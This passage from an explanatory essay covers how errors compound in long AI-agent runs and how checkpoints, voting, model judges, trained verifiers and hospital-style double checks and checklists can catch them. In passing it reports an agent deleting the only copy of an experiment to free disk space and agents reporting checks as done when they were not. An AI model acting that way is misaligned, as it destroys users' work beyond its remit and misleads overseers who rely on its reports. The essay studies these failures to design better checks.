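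Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even from a wrong starting point, so an inherited error did not itself count against the model. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of a long context. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors. The largest models showed almost no effect of length, but they still self-conditioned.

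"Thinking" models, trained to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Dropping old turns from the context helped the other models, but this works only if the agent no longer needs anything in those turns. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because rechecking used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

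Despite this result, there is some evidence that the problem persists in thinking models, which most current agents use. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, though far more accurate overall, were also less likely to be right when more of their earlier items were wrong. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who planted the errors themselves, because a hard problem could cause both early and late errors. But in their task, a model could safely ignore its earlier answers. An agent at step 44 of a migration can't work out the field map afresh at every step, so it may still rely on a mistaken map even if thinking stops it from imitating its earlier mistakes.

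The error rate can also rise just because a task is long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested models on puzzles that required tracking an arrangement of items through a series of moves. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves. It solved 34% of those that needed 30, compared with the 47% expected if its error rate per move had stayed constant. Models that could use a program to do the tracking solved 76–94% of the puzzles, compared with 17–42% without one, so exact tracking is better left to a program than to a model's own reasoning.

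Multiplying success rates can also give too pessimistic an estimate, if a task doesn't need every step. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. The models passed 93% of the requests when they came singly. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual requests predicts about 41% success on the 20-request chains, but the models passed 74%, or 61% if chains that no model passed are included. Part of the gap arose because few of the links were binding and a successful run typically needed only 14 calls, so an agent could skip some of the nominal work. Designers should therefore count only the steps on which the result depends.

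### A model with two states

The simplest way to allow for bursts is to let the risk depend on the previous step. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one and b the chance after a wrong one. Over a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at

share wrong = a / (a + 1 − b)

With the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured for coding agents, 3.0% and 40.4%, the model gives a share of 4.8%. With the rates for computer use, 5.3% and 58.1%, it gives 11.2%. Both results are close to the shares in the labelled runs, so the model describes the data reasonably well.

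The chance of a run with no mistakes at all is

P(no mistakes) = (1 − a)^n

b does not appear in this formula, because a run without mistakes never has a step that follows one. Guo and colleagues make the same point about their own bound. For coding, the chance of 100 clean steps is 4.8%. Someone who put the average error rate of 4.8% per step into the simple formula would get 0.7%, about a seventh of that. With the same average, errors that come in bursts spoil fewer runs than errors spread evenly. Anyone who takes an error rate from an audit should therefore count how often a correct step leads to a wrong one, and leave out the wrong steps that follow.

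The two-state model tracks steps but not the work they produce, so it misses cases where a burst ends but the field map is still wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore sketch a model in which the work is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their example, at each step, clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated work is never cleaned, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of being cleaned, about 60% have not failed. The numbers are illustrative, but in this model survival depends heavily on the rate of repair, and a checkpoint is one way to raise that rate.

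### Adding checkpoints to the formula

Divide a run of n steps into blocks of m steps, with a check at the end of each. The check has a catch rate c, the share of faulty blocks it detects, and the agent or its supervisor repairs a share r of what it catches. Assume for now that an error that slips past its check ruins the run. If A = (1 − e)^m is the chance that a block is clean, then

P(block is good) = A + (1 − A) × c × r

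P(success) = [A + (1 − A) × c × r]^(n/m)

Without checks, the 100-step run with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time. A check every 10 steps, with a catch rate of 80% and a repair rate of 90%, raises that to 76%. Each 10-step block is error-free 90.4% of the time, and the check and repair fix 72% of the rest, so 97.3% of blocks end up correct. The run succeeds if all ten blocks are correct, and the probability of that is 0.973^10, or about 76%.

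There is as much reason to doubt the repair rate as the catch rate, because agents repaired their mistakes poorly in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. If only 30% of catches led to a repair, the same ten checks would raise success to just 47%.

Checks also reject good work. Let f be the false alarm rate (the share of clean blocks that the check rejects) and d the chance that someone breaks a clean block while trying to fix it. The first term of the formula then becomes A × (1 − f × d). With f at 10% and d at 20%, success drops from 76% to 63%. Because unnecessary repairs can lower success this much, alarms are worth confirming before anyone changes the work.

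False alarms are common even when the check is good, because most blocks are clean. With a 10% false alarm rate, only 46% of the alarms in this example are real. If the same check ran after every step, when 1% of the work is faulty, only 7% of its alarms would be real. An agent or a person who keeps getting false alarms has good reason to start ignoring them.

If each check takes as much work as 2 steps and each alarm means redoing a block of 10, the ten checks add about 37 steps to the run. They may still reduce the total work. A firm that could recognise failed runs and restart them would need about 270 steps per success without checks and about 180 with them.

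### How far apart to put them

Checkpoint spacing has little effect in the formula as it stands. With catch and repair rates fixed at 80% and 90%, a single check at step 100 gives 82% success, better than ten checks, because it has to work only once, however many errors there are, and each additional check is another chance to miss.

The fixed repair rate is a flaw because repair usually means redoing the block, and a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. The table therefore sets the repair rate to the chance of completing the block without errors in one new attempt.

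| Check every | Repair rate | Success, catch rate 50% | Success, catch rate 80% | Success, catch rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95% | 59% | 79% | 91% |
| 10 steps | 90% | 58% | 76% | 87% |
| 25 steps | 78% | 56% | 70% | 79% |
| 50 steps | 61% | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 48% | 55% | 59% |

Checking more often now helps, but mostly when the checks have a high catch rate. Going from one check to twenty adds 11 percentage points at a catch rate of 50% and 32 points at 95%. A firm that checks every 10 steps gains 18 points by raising the catch rate from 50% to 80%, but only about 1 point by keeping the 50% check and running it every 5 steps.

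The table probably overstates the value of widely spaced checks, because checks tend to catch a smaller share of errors when they cover a longer stretch of work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as judges of agents' steps. Their accuracy at locating the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, although one model's accuracy stayed fairly steady with explicit reasoning switched on.

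Checks raise the success rate less when errors cluster. If the average error rate is 1% and 40% of wrong steps are followed by another, then only 0.6% of correct steps are followed by a wrong one. A run then succeeds 54% of the time without checks and 85% of the time with ten, a gain of 31 percentage points, compared with 39 when errors are independent.

Bursts do more harm during repair. Suppose the agent redoes a block with the wrong work still in its context, which gives it a 40% chance of starting with another wrong step. The chance of ten clean steps in a row then falls from 90% to 55%, and the chance of success with ten checks falls from 76% to 58%. This case is pessimistic because some of the measured 40% reflects hard tasks rather than the effect of earlier errors. Even so, restarting from the last approved work in a fresh context is likely to help much more than telling the agent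 to try again.

### Where to put them

Equal spacing is convenient for a formula, but steps differ in how much depends on them. The value of a check at a particular point is roughly

V = P × c × (L − R) − (1 − P) × f × F − K

where P is the chance that the work contains a mistake by then, L the loss if nobody finds it until later, R the cost of repairing it now, F the cost of a false alarm and K the cost of the check. A check is worth most where a mistake is likely, easy to detect, cheap to fix now and expensive to fix later.

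That favours a check before the first step. Correcting a brief takes almost no effort, while an error in it can spoil everything that follows. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault arose while the system was setting up the task. In most of those 13, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the question or a different question. No later check against the team's instructions could have found this, because the team had answered the question it received. The check before the first step therefore has to compare the brief with the original request.

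The next natural places for checks are the ends of stages. A finished field map or converted file can be tested as a whole, which raises the catch rate, and the next stage has not yet built on it. In the billing run, checks after steps 10, 30, 60 and 90, each with an 80% catch rate, would raise success from 37% to 66% if each repair redoes one stage. Four checks at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give 63%. This small difference leaves out the main advantage of checking at the end of a stage, which is having finished work to test. At step 20, only half the field map would exist.

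If the firm can run only a few checks, they are usually most useful in the early stages, because faults tend to enter early, as they did in Wang and colleagues' audit. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on written procedures and found that, for most models, the first error fell in the first 10–40% of the procedure. The coding agents in the previous audits made their first errors later, so a firm should look at its own failed runs before it puts all its checks at the start.

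It is easy to forget the last stage boundary, the delivery of the result. Wan and colleagues found that, excluding chains that no model passed, in 77% of failed chains the agent had brought the simulated services to the correct final state and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. A check of only the services' final state would have passed all of these runs.

Irreversible actions need a check even when the work is probably sound. Suppose earlier checks have reduced the chance of a bad load at step 90 to 5%. A check that catches 80% of bad loads and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would prevent 4 wrongful deletions in 100 runs and raise 9 or 10 false alarms. The check is worthwhile if losing the old records is worse than running about 25 checks and handling two or three false alarms, which it almost certainly is. The Boston drug study showed that hospitals have the same weak point at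 the bedside.

Agents sometimes take irreversible actions that are not in the plan. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built correctly and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A checkpoint at a fixed step would have missed the deletion. The harness has to stop for a check whenever the agent attempts certain types of action, such as deleting files or sending a payment.

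### Checking every step

The extreme case is to check every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that did this for a million consecutive steps while solving the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent with an error rate of one in a thousand would make about a thousand mistakes.

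MAKER gives each move to a fresh instance of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is a single rival answer, the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

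At p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so an attempt at the whole puzzle should succeed 99.9% of the time. MAKER solved it without an error.

The formula favors voting over every checkpoint in the table, but it assumes that votes err independently and that the right answer is always the most likely one. Under those assumptions, a lead of two votes would raise the success rate of a 100-step run with 99% accuracy per step from 37% to 99%, for about twice the cost. Neither assumption would have held at step 17 of the billing run, where nothing in the brief explained the letter R. Voting makes a model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If only 40% of votes at that step had kept the field, voting until one option led by three would have kept it 23% of the time.

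Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sample moves twice, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run the model erred unusually often on a few moves for no apparent reason, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

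Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. In their running-total task, a majority vote at each turn improved a mid-sized model only slightly. One likely reason is that their voters shared a long record of earlier answers, including the errors, while MAKER's voters saw no such record.

Most tasks require more context than this. The position of the disks is all a model needs to choose the next move, but a model converting billing records may need details of a test refund from 36 steps earlier. Votes are also hard to count when two correct scripts can differ in every line. Longer steps make this worse because a whole sequence has to match before it counts as a vote. At 99% accuracy per move, asking each model for 1,000 moves at once would multiply the cost by about 23,000.

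Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy in advance, and they acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They have begun to let models divide up a task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but it is unclear how much other work can be cut into pieces that small. In a migration, voting would suit a job such as marking each of thousands of free-text notes as a refund or a charge, because each note is short, the rule is always the same and there are only two possible answers.

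## Designing checks that catch what the worker missed

Ten checks with a catch rate of 80% can double a 100-step run's chance of success, but only if they can detect the kinds of errors the agent makes. In the billing run, comparing record counts and totals would not have caught the faulty refunds, no matter how often the agent did it.

The agent can review its own work, or the harness can pass the work to a second copy of the model, a different model, or a verifier trained to find mistakes. A program can test the work against the files or records, and a human expert can review it. These checks differ in cost and, more importantly, in how likely they are to repeat the worker's mistake. A check is independent if the checker doesn't see the worker's conclusion and is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Hospitals have tried for decades to get this kind of check from a second nurse.

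### When one nurse checks another

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it, especially if it is high-risk. In an independent double check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares something that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "Five millilitres, yes?"

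Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for 94% of them. Only 36 of these checks were independent, and the other 3,296 were primed.

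Where policy required a double check, doing one made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The rule requiring two people mostly produced primed checks, and there were too few independent ones to show whether those work.

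The nurses also double-checked 416 doses when policy did not require it, and the odds of an error in these doses were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may already have a doubt and can tell a colleague where to look. But careful nurses may also ask more often, so the checks themselves might not explain the difference.

Earlier research on double-checking is inconclusive. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. Two of those three measured errors, and one of the two found significantly fewer with double-checking. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In the most direct comparison of independent and primed checks, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Double-checking caught the wrong dose in 33%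 of cases, compared with 9% for single-checking, and independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. However, the groups were small, and the researchers used a different drug in each.

A check can miss an error even when it covers the step where the error occurred. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 mistakes in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

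The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* recommends keeping independent checks but using them judiciously. That seems reasonable, since most of the evidence against double-checking concerns checks that were not independent. Hospital records may not show which checks were independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a signature for a completed double check need not mean that the second nurse verified anything independently. Likewise, a "verified" entry in an agent's log need not mean that an independent check took place.

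### Checks that bring in new information

In a bar-code system, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package before giving a dose, and software compares both with the order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses in a teaching hospital that was introducing such a system. Errors other than early or late doses fell by 41%, from 11.5% to 6.8% of doses, and errors that could have harmed the patient fell by about half. Transcription errors, which had affected 6.1% of orders, disappeared, presumably because nobody had to copy orders by hand any more.

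This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the hospital may have contributed, and Poon and colleagues measured potential harm rather than actual injuries. The system also included electronic records, so the results can't be attributed to the scanner alone. PSNet's *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (2010) summarises a review of wider research, which found that bar codes did not unequivocally reduce errors but did help identify errors that standard techniques miss.

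A scanner has an advantage over a nurse who has been told what to expect, because it reads the package itself instead of relying on a colleague's description. But it checks only that the package matches the order, so it will pass the wrong drug if that is what the doctor ordered.

To catch a bad order, a checker has to know what the order should have been. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (Leape and colleagues, 1999) studied an intensive-care unit where a senior pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds and stayed available during the day. Preventable harm from ordering errors fell 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. In a coronary unit without a pharmacist on rounds, the rate was 10.9 before the change and 12.4 after. This is stronger evidence than the bar-code study because it includes a comparison unit and measures actual harm, but it covered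 one hospital and each sample had only 50 to 75 patients. *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues) later reported fewer prescribing errors and less harm in a different health system.

The pharmacist knew things the doctors didn't, and could use that knowledge while they were still deciding what to prescribe. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. But in the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues audited, no response to a detected problem fully removed the mistake. A good check therefore includes a person, or a rule in the harness, that acts on the problems it finds.

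### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks, tested separately, each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. But errors that get past one check are often hard for the next one too. If the second check catches only 30% of what the first missed, 14% of errors get through, more than three times the share expected from testing each check separately.

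More generally, if each check misses a share m of errors and φ is the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.53 | 38% | 12% |
| 0.63 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% |

The values 0.34 and 0.53 come from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 configurations of language models judged labels for online products. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 when their models belonged to the same family and 0.34 when they did not. These judges assessed short items rather than long runs, so the table only illustrates the size of the effect. A model from a different family is still a better second checker than one from the same family, but its errors are far from independent of the first checker's.

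A weaker second check can be better than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons than the first check. If the first check misses 20% of errors, adding an independent check that catches half of all errors would leave 10% undetected. Adding a correlated check that catches 80% of all errors, but only 30% of those the first check missed, would leave 14%. A firm choosing a second check should therefore measure how many of the first check's misses each candidate catches, for example by planting errors in finished work.

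Large panels of judges run into the same limit. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a panel of n judges carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models, which makes a panel of all nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39).

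Varying the judges has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Shared errors may also become a bigger problem as models improve. Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

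### When models review each other's work

Self-review is the easiest check to run, but the evidence for it is poor. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without external feedback. One reason may be that models are too lenient with their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and then each model judged the wrong answers of all six. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for each judge's general leniency and how readily judges accepted each model's errors.

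Reviewing work in a fresh session, where the reviewer no longer sees the reasoning that led to a mistake, did not significantly improve error detection in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). The study used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real, was 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one.

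Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude on Claude's own work. The errors were planted rather than natural, and Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because their origin was uncertain. The results support adding a different model of at least similar strength, but not replacing a capable reviewer with a weaker one for the sake of variety.

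### Judges that read the whole run

Reviewing a long run is harder than reviewing a finished document because the judge also has to find the step where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete records of runs and asked each to name the first mistake. The models identified the exact step in 7% to 27% of failed coding runs and 23% to 32% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's coding score from 22% to 49%. On short scientific analyses, with a median of fewer than ten steps, the best model found the exact step 63% of the time. A judge is therefore more likely to find an error if it reviews one stage at a time.

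The judges scored much higher on detecting whether a run had failed at all, with F1 scores of up to 88% on computer use. But three-quarters of the computer-use runs in the benchmark had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%. Catch rates and false alarm rates, which follow from the published scores, are more informative.

| Judge | Work | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
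| GPT-5.5 | Coding | 82% | about 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 32% | about 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 98% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 92% | about 51% |

If one in ten blocks of work were faulty, a judge with GPT-5.5's rates on coding would raise about six false alarms for every real one. Newer models may do better, but a firm should measure how often a judge catches faults and how often it flags sound work on the firm's own runs before letting it stop the work.

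Models can be trained to do this job. Rahman and colleagues built a verifier called Scout from a small open model with 4 billion parameters, using 1,904 coding and computer-use runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. They first had a larger model explain each label, and kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout trained on these explanations, then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own analyses and earned a reward for agreeing with the labels. For a failed run, the reward was

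reward = 0.7 × (R_c × R_i) + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout recognised, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it caught, and V is 1 if it judged the run as a whole correctly and 0 otherwise. The multiplication matters because most steps are correct. If the reward averaged the two shares, a verifier could earn half marks by approving every step. With the product, it earns nothing for its judgement of the steps unless it catches mistakes and also leaves good work alone.

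Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. They also used it to choose the best of several finished runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same role reached 84.3%. Success rose less on software repairs, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on biological analyses, which were not part of Scout's training, from 50.1% to 53.2%. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably explains why it helped most there. The Terminal-Bench comparison covers only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks.

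*AgentProcessBench* gives some evidence that training helps. It contains 1,000 mostly shorter runs, with human labels for 8,509 steps. The best of 20 models agreed with the labels on 82% of steps but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 66% of runs. The researchers examined two models' mistakes in detail and found that both called steps correct too often and often confused harmless exploration with useful or mistaken steps. Training one model on 800 of the runs raised its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55% to 75%.

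Judging steps can also help choose among finished runs. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked one of eight attempts at each research question, it was right 57% of the time if it considered only whether an attempt had succeeded, and 64% if it also considered the quality of the steps. Majority voting reached 49%. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the questions, the most any method of choosing could achieve. A firm that wanted to attempt a migration several times would have to use test copies of its data. Choosing among the attempts would not help if they had all dropped the same field.

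### Letting the checker look for itself

A reviewer that reads only the worker's account may be unable to tell when the account is wrong. Checking whether repeated attempts agree can also miss errors. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts gave different values, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

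Their system uses the same model as worker and checker, but gives the checker the source files and the tools to examine them. It works in three stages, each with a fresh context:

1. A resolver takes the points on which the attempts disagree and looks for evidence that would decide between them.
2. A challenger takes the points on which they agree, thinks of ways each could be wrong, and tests those.
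3. An adjudicator weighs both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.

In their example, the task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final one. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million, but the resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft. The vote would also have kept the figure in dollars, as all three attempts did, but the challenger finds from the source that it should be in euros.

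Across five sets of office and coding tasks, choosing the best attempt this way raised scores by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. Making the corrections as well raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A checker needs guidance on what to look for as well as access to the evidence. One with the same files and tools, but without the three-stage procedure or Zhang and colleagues' written guide to common failures, achieved only about half of the gain from choosing the best attempt.

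These gains are consistent with the poor results for self-review. The checker is still the same model, but its answer now depends partly on what is in the files. The improvement is modest because the model also decides which files to open and how to interpret them.

A check's effect also depends on how the system uses its result. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models judged proposed solutions, and a verification signal then replaced one of their votes. The panel became more accurate, but the signal changed the outcome only where the other votes were nearly split. Only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were such cases, so a single vote could not have corrected the other 370, however good the evidence behind it. If a test has a low false alarm rate, failing it should therefore stop the work, even when every reviewer approves.

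### Choosing checks for the billing run

Suppose the firm wants to check the field map after step 30. It could give a second model the original brief and access to both systems, and ask it to work out for itself which old fields affect what a customer owes. A program could then compare the model's list with the map and report any differences. This would be better than the easiest review, a primed check that would give the model the map and the worker's note, which lists the R field as unused, and ask whether they look right.

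Hiding the worker's conclusion from the reviewer takes almost no extra work, but the evidence that it helps is weak. It comes mainly from the small nursing simulation, and Song's fresh sessions barely improved on self-review. There is more reason to give the reviewer the original records, because the examples the worker selected may leave out the refunds. The reviewer should also have the firm's original request, because without it, the reviewer can't spot a missing requirement.

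Comparing customers' balances in the two systems is still the best check, because the result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the R field. It would expose the mistake even if every model made it.

| Check after step 30 | What it would examine | Chance of finding the lost refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent's own map and reasoning | Low, because the agent has already dismissed the field |
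| Fresh copy of the model | The brief and records from both systems | Moderate if it examines refunds, low if it reads only the note |
| Different model | The same material | Somewhat higher, though the brief still doesn't explain the letter |
| Trained verifier | The record of steps 1–30 | Uncertain, because it has to connect the test refund at step 8 with the choice at step 17 |
| Test against the environment | Balances for a converted sample of accounts | Very high if the sample includes refunds |
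| Human expert | The list of fields the agent plans to drop | High if the person knows the old system |

The chances in the table are estimates based on how the run went wrong, not measured rates. Based on these estimates, it seems best to start with the balance test and then ask the expert one specific question, such as "What does the R field mean?" Someone in the billing department could probably answer it in a minute. Asking the same person to approve the whole map would take longer and might work less well, because people who have to approve a lot tend to stop reading closely.

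The balance test also misses errors that don't change what anyone owes, such as the agent putting customers' phone numbers in the wrong field. To catch these, the firm could give a different model a random sample of old and new records side by side, without the field map, and ask it to list every fact that had changed or disappeared.

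## Writing checklists and getting them carried out

The balance test and the question about the R field would each have saved the billing run if somebody had carried them out. Thirty steps into a migration, an agent can forget a check it read about at step 1, or report it as done when it wasn't. Surgical teams have the same trouble with precautions they all agree are sensible, and many hospitals now have the teams confirm a short list of items aloud.

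### What a checklist does

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items are reminders of things that busy people forget, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. Others make people talk. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps to come, partly in the hope that a nurse who has spoken before will speak up again if something looks wrong. The team also has to pause to go through the list, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

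Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the WHO list, describes two ways of using a checklist in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). With a read-do list, people read each item and then do it, as they would with a recipe. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and then stop to confirm they have missed nothing. The WHO list is mostly do-confirm, which suits experts doing familiar work. Read-do suits rare emergencies, when nobody can rely on habit.

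A harness can run a read-do checklist by giving the agent each instruction only after it has finished the previous one. It can run a do-confirm checklist by letting the agent work freely, then holding the result at the end of a stage until it meets a list of conditions, which engineers call acceptance criteria. For the billing run, read-do makes sense for the deletion, where the order of actions matters, and do-confirm for the field map, which an agent could reasonably build in many ways.

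### Trials in hospitals

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Other changes during the study could have affected this before-and-after comparison, so the researchers kept it under a year to limit them. Later evaluations were also favourable. *Surgical checklists* (2013) cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%.

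Ontario then told its hospitals to use a surgical checklist and to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a fall in the odds of death of more than about 20%, which excludes an effect as big as the one in the eight hospitals.

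Two studies with better comparisons supported checklists. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals, in which five surgical specialties started using the WHO list one after another, in random order, and each served as a control until its turn came. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. In the Netherlands, Eefje de Vries and colleagues (2010) tested SURPASS, a set of checklists that follows the patient from admission to discharge, with different staff responsible for each part. *Effect of a Comprehensive Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes* reports that complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients in the six hospitals that used it and did not change in five others that carried on as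 before. The study did not assign hospitals at random, but the comparison group makes a general improvement in Dutch surgery an unlikely explanation.

The two largest randomised trials of checklists, both outside surgery, found that staff changed their practices but patients fared no better. The BetterBirth trial gave 60 Indian birth centres a childbirth checklist and eight months of coaching, and compared them with 60 control centres. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau et al., 2017) reports that after two months, birth attendants carried out 73% of the recommended practices in the coached centres and 42% in the control centres. However, across some 157,000 births, the rate of death or severe maternal complications within a week was 15.1% in the coached centres and 15.3% in the control centres. In Brazil, Cavalcanti et al. (2016) randomised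 118 intensive-care units, half of which adopted a checklist for the daily round, with goals for each patient and prompts to the doctors. *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists* reports that several practices improved, including the use of lighter sedation, but found no difference in deaths after adjustment.

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested read-do lists by putting 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. The teams missed 6% of critical steps with a checklist and 23% when working from memory. The trial measured missed steps, not deaths, though the two are closely linked in a cardiac arrest.

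### Why the results conflict

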